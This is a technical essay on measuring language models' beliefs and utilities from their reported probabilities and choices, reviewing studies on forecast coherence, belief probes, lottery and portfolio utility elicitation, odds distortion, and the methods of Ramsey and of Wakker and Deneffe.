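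Across 100 such forecasting problems, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, and about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with every model's average squared error between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Andrews and Sarkar note that nothing guarantees this, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. They also found that irrelevant details in a prompt could raise incoherence tenfold, which matters if an analyst asks for the probability in one prompt and the decision in another.

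Consistency can even reduce accuracy. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to revise its probabilities when it receives new evidence. Revising them exactly as probability theory requires often led to worse results on the task than using a looser rule of thumb. They infer that the models start with faulty assumptions about the world, and that reasoning correctly from those assumptions carries the errors into the answer.

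### Bets and other decisions

Betting seems a natural way to test whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports. If a model reports a 60% chance of an event, it should accept a bet that wins 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, because the average gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the same direction as their beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites the results as evidence that models' bets and beliefs can be inconsistent.

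However, a risk-averse agent could believe the 60% and still refuse the bet. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes the more basic objection that bets reveal what people believe because people want the winnings, but a language model can't receive a payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. The same objection applies to rewarding a model for accurate forecasts.

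Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this problem by comparing bets with many other kinds of question. They used records of patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and descriptions of social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each domain. Three were about how likely something was, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, and 13 required a decision that depended on that likelihood.

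They then assumed that a single number *z* lay behind all 16 answers to a case, and modelled each decision as

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where β is positive and each question has its own α and β. If the model has something like a belief, the *z* inferred from some of its answers should predict the rest. For the most capable models it did. Given two cases with different answers, the prediction ranked them correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more elaborate version with two hidden numbers per case predicted no better. Weaker models were much less predictable.

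The single reported probability also did well for the best models, preserving more than 90% of the predictive power of the *z* inferred from all the other answers. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

As with the paid contracts, this shows only that the reports rank cases correctly, not that the numbers are the right size. Smolin and Wilder fixed the scale of *z* by assuming that the reported probability equals it on average, so a model that inflated all its reports would have an inflated *z*. Their study also gives some evidence about size, because many of the questions implied a definite threshold. Depending on the question, they told the model to act if the probability exceeded 33%, that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that gains 2 or loses 1. Under all three descriptions, a risk-neutral agent would switch to acting at a probability of one in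 three. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the required thresholds. If it had been acting on probabilities well below the ones it reported, it would have switched at too high a reported probability.

Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability to place a bet. Even for GPT-5.6 Terra, the evidence comes from prompts that state a threshold, costs or odds. Such prompts give the model a reason to work out a probability and compare it with a cutoff, which a bare request for a diagnosis does not.

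Small models often act against the probabilities they report, even when the prompt states the costs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with the cost of each error and asked for a probability and a decision. In one case, supporting a student who would have stayed anyway cost 100 and failing to support one who then dropped out cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if it thinks the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The models' decisions often conflicted with the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also changed when the prompt included the costs, which should not affect how likely a student is to drop out.

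The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities justified. This made the models substantially more coherent, including in subjects the training didn't cover. The training never used the true outcomes, so it taught the models to act on their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

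If a model's reports are doubtful and its behaviour is ambiguous, researchers can look at its internal activity instead. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach because researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model but have no such access to a person's brain. The main tool is the probe. Mazeika and colleagues used probes to decode a model's utilities, but here they have to decode what the model takes to be true.

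In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this kind on statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes identified true statements very accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth in the original statements.

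A deeper difficulty is that a probe learns to reproduce whatever labels the researcher supplies, so the labels have to match what the model believes, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. It is reasonable to assume that they match for capital cities. For a patient's risk of heart disease, the researcher could train a probe on which patients turned out to be ill, but the probe would then learn to predict illness from any useful information in the network, including information the model doesn't use in its diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues make this point in defence of their own tests, which need only the model's outputs and the true outcomes.

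Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels by searching for an internal signal that behaves consistently, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the search to several probes and to sets of related claims, and notes that if no consistent signal emerges, either the model has no beliefs about the claims or the probes missed them. Even a consistent signal may not track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are consistent in the required way. They also showed that the original method was fragile when sentences contained negations.

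The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026, more directly decodes the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably identifies the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning, though they present this as a preliminary result. Such a lens might show that a model represents the concept of heart disease, but an analyst inferring the model's values from its choices would still need to know whether it assigns heart disease a probability of 0.1 or 0.4.

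In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could prove useful within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a poorer guide to their decisions. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Nobody has yet shown that such tools can recover the probability behind a particular decision accurately enough to replace the one the model reports.

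### Does the word "belief" apply?

Some critics object to the whole search. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model knows nothing, because all it does is predict the next piece of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people came to track the truth because it helped them do so. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text.

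They propose that an internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its answers. They don't conclude that models have beliefs, and they think there is little point in talking about a model's beliefs if nothing inside it meets these standards.

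Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, focuses on behaviour instead. He considers it useful to describe a system as having beliefs if its behaviour is coherent enough that knowing its beliefs and goals helps predict what it will do next. The predictions have to come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, so a clock's predictability wouldn't count. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models. The study by Smolin and Wilder is good evidence against that doubt for capable models, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question.

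Jessica Hullman (2026) satirises the dispute in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Her speaker tries to present a study that infers a model's utility function from its medical decisions and reported beliefs. The audience objects to "beliefs", then to "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and every other substitute, until time runs out. In the comments, Hullman said that she wasn't recommending casual use of "belief". She explained that the speaker faced a real difficulty, because "belief" is the normal term in decision theory for the probabilities an agent brings to a problem, and nobody minds applying it to an imaginary rational agent.

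Her readers were divided. One found the post belittling and argued that "belief" implies a kind of consciousness and, unlike the more technical substitutes, risks leading people to treat a machine as a person. Another compared the research to a 1987 study in which the economist John Rust worked out how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. Rust's method relied on Zurcher's decisions and would have worked the same way if Zurcher had not been human.

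The objection about consciousness is a good reason to define the word whenever the audience might misunderstand it, but it doesn't affect the inference of utilities, which requires only a number that functions as a probability in the model's decisions. It would be a much more serious objection that no such number exists, because a cost ratio fitted to the model's reports would then describe nothing. For weak models, that objection may often be correct.

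The same model can also reach different conclusions about the same case on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason several times about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. An analyst who asks for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another may therefore be pairing a probability from one line of reasoning with a decision from another. Asking for both in the same reply, as in the contract experiment, avoids this mismatch but lets the stated probability influence the decision.

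Smolin and Wilder let the model reason once, copied the conversation, and put each question to a separate copy, so the copies shared the reasoning but couldn't see each other's answers. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. However, the prompt told the models to reason about how likely the event was, and a model that has just done so may rely on that likelihood more than it would if simply asked for a decision.

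## Does writing the odds into the question solve the problem?

An analyst who doubts a model's reported probabilities can state the odds in the question instead. The model then chooses between lotteries without having to judge how likely each outcome is, and the analyst can use the stated odds to solve for its utilities.

### The standard lottery method

The standard method of measuring utility is the one used to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. For any other outcome, there is some chance of the best at which a lottery between the best and the worst seems as good as having that outcome for certain, and that chance is the outcome's utility.

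In the diagnosis case, the best outcome is a correct diagnosis, with a utility of 1, and the worst is a missed illness, with a utility of 0. Suppose a model finds a guaranteed false alarm as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of a correct diagnosis and a 25% chance of a miss. The false alarm then has a utility of 0.75. That is 0.25 below a correct diagnosis, while a miss is 1 below, so a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The question doesn't include a patient's record, so the model's beliefs about a patient can't distort the answer.

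The analyst can then apply the ratio to real records. A model with a cost ratio of 4 should switch diagnoses when it assigns a patient a 20% risk. If it switches when the true risk is 10%, it must be overestimating the risk.

Writing the odds into the question works only if the model has a single switching point. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open-weight models a choice between a sure $20 and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. If $10 has a utility of 0 and $30 a utility of 1, a model that starts choosing the lottery at 60% gives $20 a utility of about 0.6. A model that cares only about average winnings switches at 50%. Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their money, so they were testing consistency, not measuring utilities. They also tested whether a preference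 between two lotteries survives when both are mixed with the same third lottery. If it doesn't, utilities measured with one set of lotteries won't predict choices in another. Models that reasoned before answering did better on these and similar tests.

### Choosing a portfolio with one token

Buchanan and Foster fit utilities to many choices instead of searching for points of indifference. They asked models to choose between two annual investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies around its average. One might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to reply with a single token, "A" or "B".

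For such replies, the rule that turns a model's scores into probabilities is the logit formula. With u(i) as the score of token *i* and τ as the temperature, the rule, called softmax, is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ), where the sum runs over every token *j* in the vocabulary.

This matches a random utility model in which an agent adds Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, to each score and picks the highest total. If ε is a Gumbel draw, exp(−ε) is distributed like the ringing time of an alarm clock that, until it rings, is equally likely to ring at any moment. Token *i* has the highest total exactly when its clock, sped up by a factor of exp(u(i)/τ), rings first. The probability of that is the clock's speed divided by the sum of all the clocks' speeds, which is the softmax formula.

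The match holds for any scores at all, however. A model that always favoured the letter A would have "utilities" too, and they would describe a liking for a letter. Buchanan and Foster therefore assume that, apart from a constant shared by all the tokens in a prompt, each score equals κ × V, where V depends only on the portfolio and κ is the same for every menu. For V they use

V = μ − β × R, with R = σ² + μ²

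where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A model with β = 0 cares only about the average return, and one with a positive β is averse to risk. Suppose one portfolio offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another offers 10% with a standard deviation of 35%. The values of R are 125 and 1,325, so the second portfolio adds 5 to μ and 1,200 to R. A model is indifferent if β is 5/1,200, or about 0.0042, and chooses the safer portfolio if β is higher.

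The equation to estimate is

score of A − score of B = α + κ × (difference in μ) − κβ × (difference in R) + error

Here α is the advantage that "A" gets from its label and position. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster swapped the portfolios and took half the difference between the two score gaps. If the gap is 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, the portfolios account for a gap of 1 and position for 0.5. They then ran a regression, in which κ is the slope on return and β is minus the slope on R divided by κ. For closed models, they sampled 20 answers to each of 400 menus in both orders and fitted the same equation by maximum likelihood.

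The portfolio prompt does not fully specify the odds, because it gives only the mean and standard deviation of the returns. This form of V needs nothing more, but a model whose utility has another shape would have to guess more about the returns, such as the chance of a crash, and its guess would become part of the estimated β.

### Six checks on the scores

Before estimating β, Buchanan and Foster checked whether twelve models' choices were consistent with stable utilities. Each check gives a score from 0 to 1.

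| Check | What the model sees | What it should do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two-option menu | Answer only "A" or "B" | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio listed twice | Choose each letter half the time | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and less risk | Prefer it | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, two at a time | Avoid cycles | 0.86–1.00 |
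| Continuity | A portfolio that improves in steps, against a fixed one | Pass through indifference | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two portfolios, then the same two plus one worse than both | Keep the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

The perfect continuity scores mean little. A model passes if it prefers the fixed portfolio at one step and the changing one at another, so a model that jumped abruptly from one strong preference to the opposite would also pass.

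Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the more demanding test. The logit formula guarantees it within one prompt, because the odds between two options depend only on their own scores. But adding a third option changes the prompt, so the model computes new scores. Both Claude models got roughly 0.5 on this test, and a result of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds between the original two portfolios.

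Reflexivity was the other weak point. When shown the same portfolio twice, several models gave the same letter almost every time. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since either letter leads to the same portfolio, but their appendix shows that position also decided some choices between different portfolios. In the seven open-weight models, it decided none of the choices where one portfolio was plainly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios with nearly equal utilities. This matters for the standard lottery method, which looks for the point where two options are equally good. An analyst who lists the options in only one order may measure the model's tendency to pick the first one.

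### What the twelve models preferred

| Model | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
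| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.004 |

Every model was averse to risk, but to very different degrees. Suppose a model holds a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 20%. Qwen 3 8B would need about 1.6 percentage points of extra return to accept a standard deviation of 30% instead, and Ministral would need about 7.

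For the open-weight models, the equation explained 89 to 98% of the variation in the score gaps. But Buchanan and Foster had chosen the menus to be as informative as possible, which favours large differences between portfolios. On randomly drawn menus, the equation explained 48 to 71%. The estimates of β hardly changed, so the equation captures the average trade-off well but many individual choices less accurately. Oddly, it also implies that Ministral's utility, with a β of 0.011, peaks at a return of about 44% and then declines, although a portfolio with a standard deviation of 55% will often return more than that.

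Rewording the prompt changed the estimates more. Buchanan and Foster asked the same questions in a terser format, and the β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, which moved it from the most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models to the fourth most. The estimates for the larger models changed less, but anyone who claims that one company's model is more cautious than another's should specify the prompt.

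### A test against a known answer

Nobody knows the true utilities of a person or of an ordinary language model, so an analyst can usually check only whether the fitted utilities predict further choices. Buchanan and Foster instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular β, so they knew the correct value when they tried to recover it from menus that weren't in the training data.

For each training menu, they calculated the gap in scores that an investor with the target β would have, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that value. They also penalised the model for favouring a position or reacting to a dominated third option.

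| Target β | Recovered β | Standard error | Score for irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (nearly indifferent to risk) | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.95 |
| 0.0045 (averse to risk) | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.80 |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster report that they lie within them. Such an interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and by their own figures both targets are more than three away. The gaps are still too small to matter in practice, and recovering two such different attitudes from the same base model is good evidence that the estimator works when its assumptions hold.

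Those assumptions held because the training gave the model a utility of exactly the form that the estimator assumes, by shaping the scores that the estimator reads. The success therefore can't show that an ordinary model's preferences have that form. The model's beliefs also couldn't have interfered, because the target depended only on numbers printed in the prompt. A harder test would be to train a model to misjudge patients' risks and to weigh the two errors in a known ratio, then see whether an analyst could recover both the misjudged risks and the ratio.

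One-token answers also leave out anything a model would have concluded by reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster describe their estimates as the default preferences a model has before it reasons. When they let four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing, β fell by over 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B.

Reasoning made the choices less random but did not remove the position bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of "A" grew from the equivalent of about 4 percentage points of return to about 14. After a model has reasoned, its final scores also depend on the text it happened to write, so one set of scores is no longer enough to measure its preference.

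### Identification and precision

Some investments come with stated returns, but most decisions that people give a model come without odds. An analyst could use lotteries to determine the model's utilities and ordinary cases to see how the model applies them. Helzner worked out what combining the two can achieve and tested the approach on simulated agents.

The agents faced three possible outcomes. The worst had a fixed utility of 0 and the best a fixed utility of 1, so only the middle outcome's utility, *v*, was unknown. Each agent used the options' features to form beliefs about them, then chose by the logit formula, with a sensitivity *s* that set how closely its choices followed expected utility.

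Without stated odds, Helzner's simulated choices barely narrowed the estimates, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices. For example, an agent may value an option at 0.5 because it sees a 20% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the middle one, with *v* at 0.5. It would also value the option at 0.5 if it saw a 20% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the middle one, with *v* at 0.75.

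Stating the odds removes the trade-off. The log-odds of choosing the middle outcome over the worst are *s* × *v*, and the log-odds of choosing the best over the worst are *s*. Dividing the first by the second gives *v* without involving beliefs. Helzner proves that this works for any number of outcomes, provided there are at least as many lotteries as outcomes and the lotteries' odds differ in enough ways. The utilities are then identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely.

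Identification doesn't show how much we can learn from limited data. In 100 simulated data sets, Helzner compared 50 choices with unstated odds to a mix of 25 such choices and 25 lotteries. The mix narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by 0.8% and left the typical error unchanged. It also didn't improve the estimates of sensitivity, although doubling the unstated-odds choices from 25 to 50 had reduced the error in those estimates by 27%.

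For example, suppose an agent with a sensitivity of 1, the middle of the range that Helzner assumed, must choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best and the worst. It picks the middle outcome 50% of the time if *v* is 0.5 and 55% of the time if *v* is 0.7. Over 25 choices, that is a difference of about one, while chance alone typically moves the count by two or three. Telling the two values apart with reasonable confidence would take about 400 choices.

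An agent with a sensitivity of 20 would be far easier to measure. It would pick the middle outcome half the time if *v* were 0.5 but 98% of the time if *v* were 0.7, so 25 choices would be plenty. Helzner's estimates for language models are higher still. On a task with gambles on urns, GPT-4o's sensitivity was about 110 at a temperature of 0 and 52 at 1.5.

The 0.8% therefore comes from noisy agents and from lotteries that Helzner had not designed to pin down *v*. Helzner leaves better-designed lotteries, including the comparison with an even chance used here, to future work. Large samples are also easy to collect from language models, since an analyst can ask one the same question 400 times without tiring it, and with an open-weight model the analyst can read the scores directly. Lotteries are still worth trying, though the low figure is a good reason to simulate a study before running it.

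Helzner's data from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't show that the combination works on language models either, because they contained no choices with stated odds. Even in the urn task, the analysis included the urns' contents only through descriptions the models had written. With 30 options and at least 64 numbers describing how a model formed its beliefs, no amount of repetition could have identified those beliefs.

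### Do models take stated odds at face value?

The lottery method, like Mazeika and colleagues' lottery tests, assumes that a model told "75%" chooses as if the chance is 75%. But people often treat stated chances as larger or smaller than they are.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models a gambling game that 120 people also played. A coin lies in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many there are of each, picks a colour, and stakes between 5 and 95% of their points. Li and colleagues fitted a formula in which a player with no favourite colour turns the share of red boxes, *r*, into a weight:

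weight on red = rᵃ / (rᵃ + (1 − r)ᵃ)

If *a* is 1, the player takes the odds at face value. If *a* is 2, a 60% chance counts as 69% and a 90% chance as 99%. All five models had a higher *a* than the human players, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models overweight likely events and underweight unlikely ones.

Such distortion would bias the inferred cost ratio. Suppose a model's true ratio is 4 and *a* is 2. The model would be indifferent between a certain false alarm and a lottery with a stated 63% chance of a correct diagnosis, because it treats 63% as 75%. An analyst who used the stated 63% would infer a cost ratio of 2.7.

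However, there is good reason to doubt that the game measured distortion. In the fitted formula, the weight on red is also the predicted chance that the player picks red. The best strategy is to always pick the more common colour, so a player who does this gets a high *a* even with a perfect understanding of the odds. All five models picked the more common colour almost every time. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also staked around 90% of their points regardless of the odds, which is close to the strategy that maximises expected points and requires no distortion.

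Tak and colleagues estimated the weights from choices between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B used the stated odds almost exactly and valued money almost in proportion to the amount. The lotteries offered chances of winning between 30 and 70%, so the result doesn't show how the model treats the small risks that matter in much of medicine.

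Choices of this kind also can't fully separate how a model weighs the odds from how much it values money. Suppose a model finds a sure $25 as good as a 50% chance of $100. It may take the odds at face value and give $25 half the utility of $100, or it may value money in proportion to the amount and treat 50% as 25%. Likewise, an agent that squared every probability and every sum would choose exactly like one that did neither, because p² × G² exceeds S² whenever p × G exceeds S. The simplest assumption that fits is that Qwen3-4B does neither, but a milder form of the confusion between wants and beliefs remains, since we could still mistake the weight the model gives a printed probability for what it wants.

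When a model reasons by multiplying the prize by the chance and picking the larger result, it is treating the lottery as an arithmetic problem. It may invest someone's savings the same way, but its choice is weaker evidence of how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, since those outcomes have no numbers to multiply. How a model uses stated odds can also depend on the rest of the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it gave little weight to even high chances of winning and almost never gambled.

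### Known and unknown odds

A model that uses stated odds correctly may still behave differently when it has to judge the odds itself. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described people's preference for bets with known odds, and Tak and colleagues tested language models for it with two urns. One urn contained 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other contained 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing red from either won the same prize. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B, which chose erratically, and a version of Olmo 3, whose choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

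It is unclear how strong the aversion is. A model with no reason to favour either colour should find the two urns equally good, but the prompt made it choose one, and it could pick the known urn every time just to break the tie. Lowering the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switched would measure the strength of the preference. Since only red won the prize, the model may instead have avoided the unknown urn because it expected fewer red balls there. If a model preferred the known urn for bets on red and also for bets on black, no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn could explain both choices.

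If the aversion is real, utilities inferred from lotteries would be a poor guide to decisions about patients, whose records are more like the unknown urn. Suppose a model's choices between lotteries imply a loss of 4 for a miss and 0.5 for a deferral, and the model's estimate of a patient's risk of illness is a range from 5 to 15%. At the midpoint of 10%, calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the analyst predicts that the model will call the patient healthy. But if the model judges each action by the least favourable risk in its range, the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the model defers.

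An analyst who sees the deferral and trusts the lottery utilities will conclude that the model believes the risk is above 12.5%. More generally, Helzner points out that an analyst who fits expected utility to choices can mistake an aversion to unknown odds for pessimistic beliefs or, where no belief would produce the same choices, for lower sensitivity.

Such an aversion might explain why the models in Yamin and colleagues' clinical experiments deferred less once the prompt stated a probability of illness, even when that probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Stating the probability turns an uncertain risk into a known one, which makes deferring less appealing to a model that dislikes unknown odds. The sample answer in the prompt also differed, and that could explain the change instead. If the aversion is responsible, the penalty for deferring measured with stated odds will be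 too high to predict what the model does when the prompt gives none.

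## Can utilities be measured while the probabilities stay unknown?

Stating the odds can change how a model decides, but an analyst who leaves them out has to guess what the model believes. For some questions, the analyst can leave the odds unstated and still avoid guessing, by combining the model's answers so that the unknown probability cancels.

### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey's method of 1926 starts with an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as how a stranger's coin lands. Take two outcomes, A and B, that the agent doesn't value equally. Suppose it is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". If *p* is its unknown probability of heads, then

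p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B) = p × u(B) + (1 − p) × u(A)

This rearranges to (2p − 1) × (u(A) − u(B)) = 0. Because the two utilities differ, *p* must be 1/2. The analyst has found the agent's belief about the coin without stating any odds or asking the agent for a number.

Further bets on the same coin compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". As MacBride and Marion (2019) explain in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, the same factor of 1/2 multiplies every utility and drops out, which leaves u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), or

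u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

For example, if a model finds "$100 if heads, nothing if tails" as good as a guaranteed $40, then going from nothing to $40 is worth as much to it as going from $40 to $100.

With enough of these comparisons, the analyst has a utility scale and can use it to measure other beliefs. If receiving no money has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 1, the $40 has a utility of 0.5. A model that is indifferent between $40 and "$100 if this candidate wins" therefore assigns the candidate a 50% chance of winning.

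The analyst can't easily be sure that the agent doesn't care about the event. Like Mr Smith, whose money would be worth half as much to him if his wife died, the agent might value every outcome half as much if the coin lands heads. It would then pass the test for an even chance while thinking heads had a 2/3 chance. The analyst would still space the utilities correctly, since heads and tails carry equal weight in every bet, but would get the agent's belief about the coin wrong.

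### The trade-off method

Ramsey's method also needs an agent that gives an even chance a weight of one half, but people tend to give it less. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced a way to measure utilities using an event of any probability.

Call the event E, and choose two reference outcomes, *r* and a better one, *R*, for the case where E doesn't happen. Then, starting from some outcome x0, find the x1 that makes "x1 if E, *r* if not" as good as "x0 if E, *R* if not". The improvement from x0 to x1 exactly makes up for getting *r* instead of *R*. Next, find the x2 that makes "x2 if E, *r* if not" as good as "x1 if E, *R* if not". If *p* is the agent's probability for E, the two answers mean that

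p × u(x1) + (1 − p) × u(r) = p × u(x0) + (1 − p) × u(R)

p × u(x2) + (1 − p) × u(r) = p × u(x1) + (1 − p) × u(R)

Collecting the terms in *p* on the left gives

p × [u(x1) − u(x0)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

p × [u(x2) − u(x1)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by *p* shows that x0, x1 and x2 are equally spaced in utility. The value of *p* doesn't matter as long as it is above zero.

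Suppose two agents both value a sum of money at its square root but disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow. E is rain, x0 is $100, and the reference outcomes are $16 and $36.

| Agent's probability of rain | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $100 | $144 | $196 | $256 | $324 |
| 1/3 | $100 | $196 | $324 | $484 | $676 |

The agent that thinks rain is less likely takes longer steps, because it needs a larger prize in the rain to make up for the loss if it stays dry. But in both rows $196 comes out halfway between $100 and $324 in utility, which is correct, since the square roots of $100, $196 and $324 are 10, 14 and 18. An analyst who knew neither agent's belief would draw the same utility curve for both.

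Wakker and Deneffe tried this on 42 finance researchers and economics students, who imagined choosing between two foreign investments. The returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. Participants heard a little about the candidates but were given no probabilities. If candidate 1 won, the first investment paid 80,000 marks or guilders and the second paid 10,000. If candidate 2 won, the first paid 100,000, and participants filled in how much the second would have to pay for the two investments to be equally good. Their answer replaced the 100,000 in the next question.

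The researchers' answers averaged 215,000, 345,000, 503,000 and 709,000. Each step took more money than the last, so extra money was worth less to them the more they had. The students' answers were higher, running from 307,000 to 1,133,000. Wakker and Deneffe attributed this to how much students value money, but a lower opinion of candidate 2's chances would have had the same effect. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, but you can measure the shape of the curve without knowing which is right. After Wakker and Deneffe rescaled everyone's answers to run from 0 to 1, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

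They also compared their method with the standard lottery method, in an experiment about years of life after an operation. They first used their own method to find the outcomes a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way up each participant's utility scale. Someone who maximises expected utility should find these as good as a 25, 50 and 75% chance of the best outcome. The 20 people who answered the lottery questions instead gave averages of about 54, 70 and 88%. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the gap to people distorting stated odds and favouring certainty. The participants' true utilities were unknown, so the experiment can't prove which method was right, but the choice of method made a large difference.

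### Why cancelling helps with distorted odds

Language models may distort odds too. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted several theories to nine models' choices between gambles. The choices largely followed average winnings, but prospect theory, in which an agent may distort the odds and treat losses differently from gains, fitted best for eight of the nine models. The models weighed a loss between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, less than the roughly 2.25 times in the best-known estimate for people.

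The trade-off method still gives the right utilities under prospect theory, because whatever weight the agent gives to E cancels just as *p* does. For this to work, the outcomes should be all gains or all losses, and the reference outcomes should be either both worse than every *x* or both better, since in prospect theory the weight on an event can depend on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome.

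The method can distinguish the agent that squares every probability and every sum of money from the one that squares neither, which bets with a single prize can't do. The agent that squares neither adds the same amount of money at every step, while the agent that squares both adds less each time.

### What the questions demand of a model

No published study appears to have put Ramsey's questions or the trade-off questions to a language model. Such a study would have to meet several conditions.

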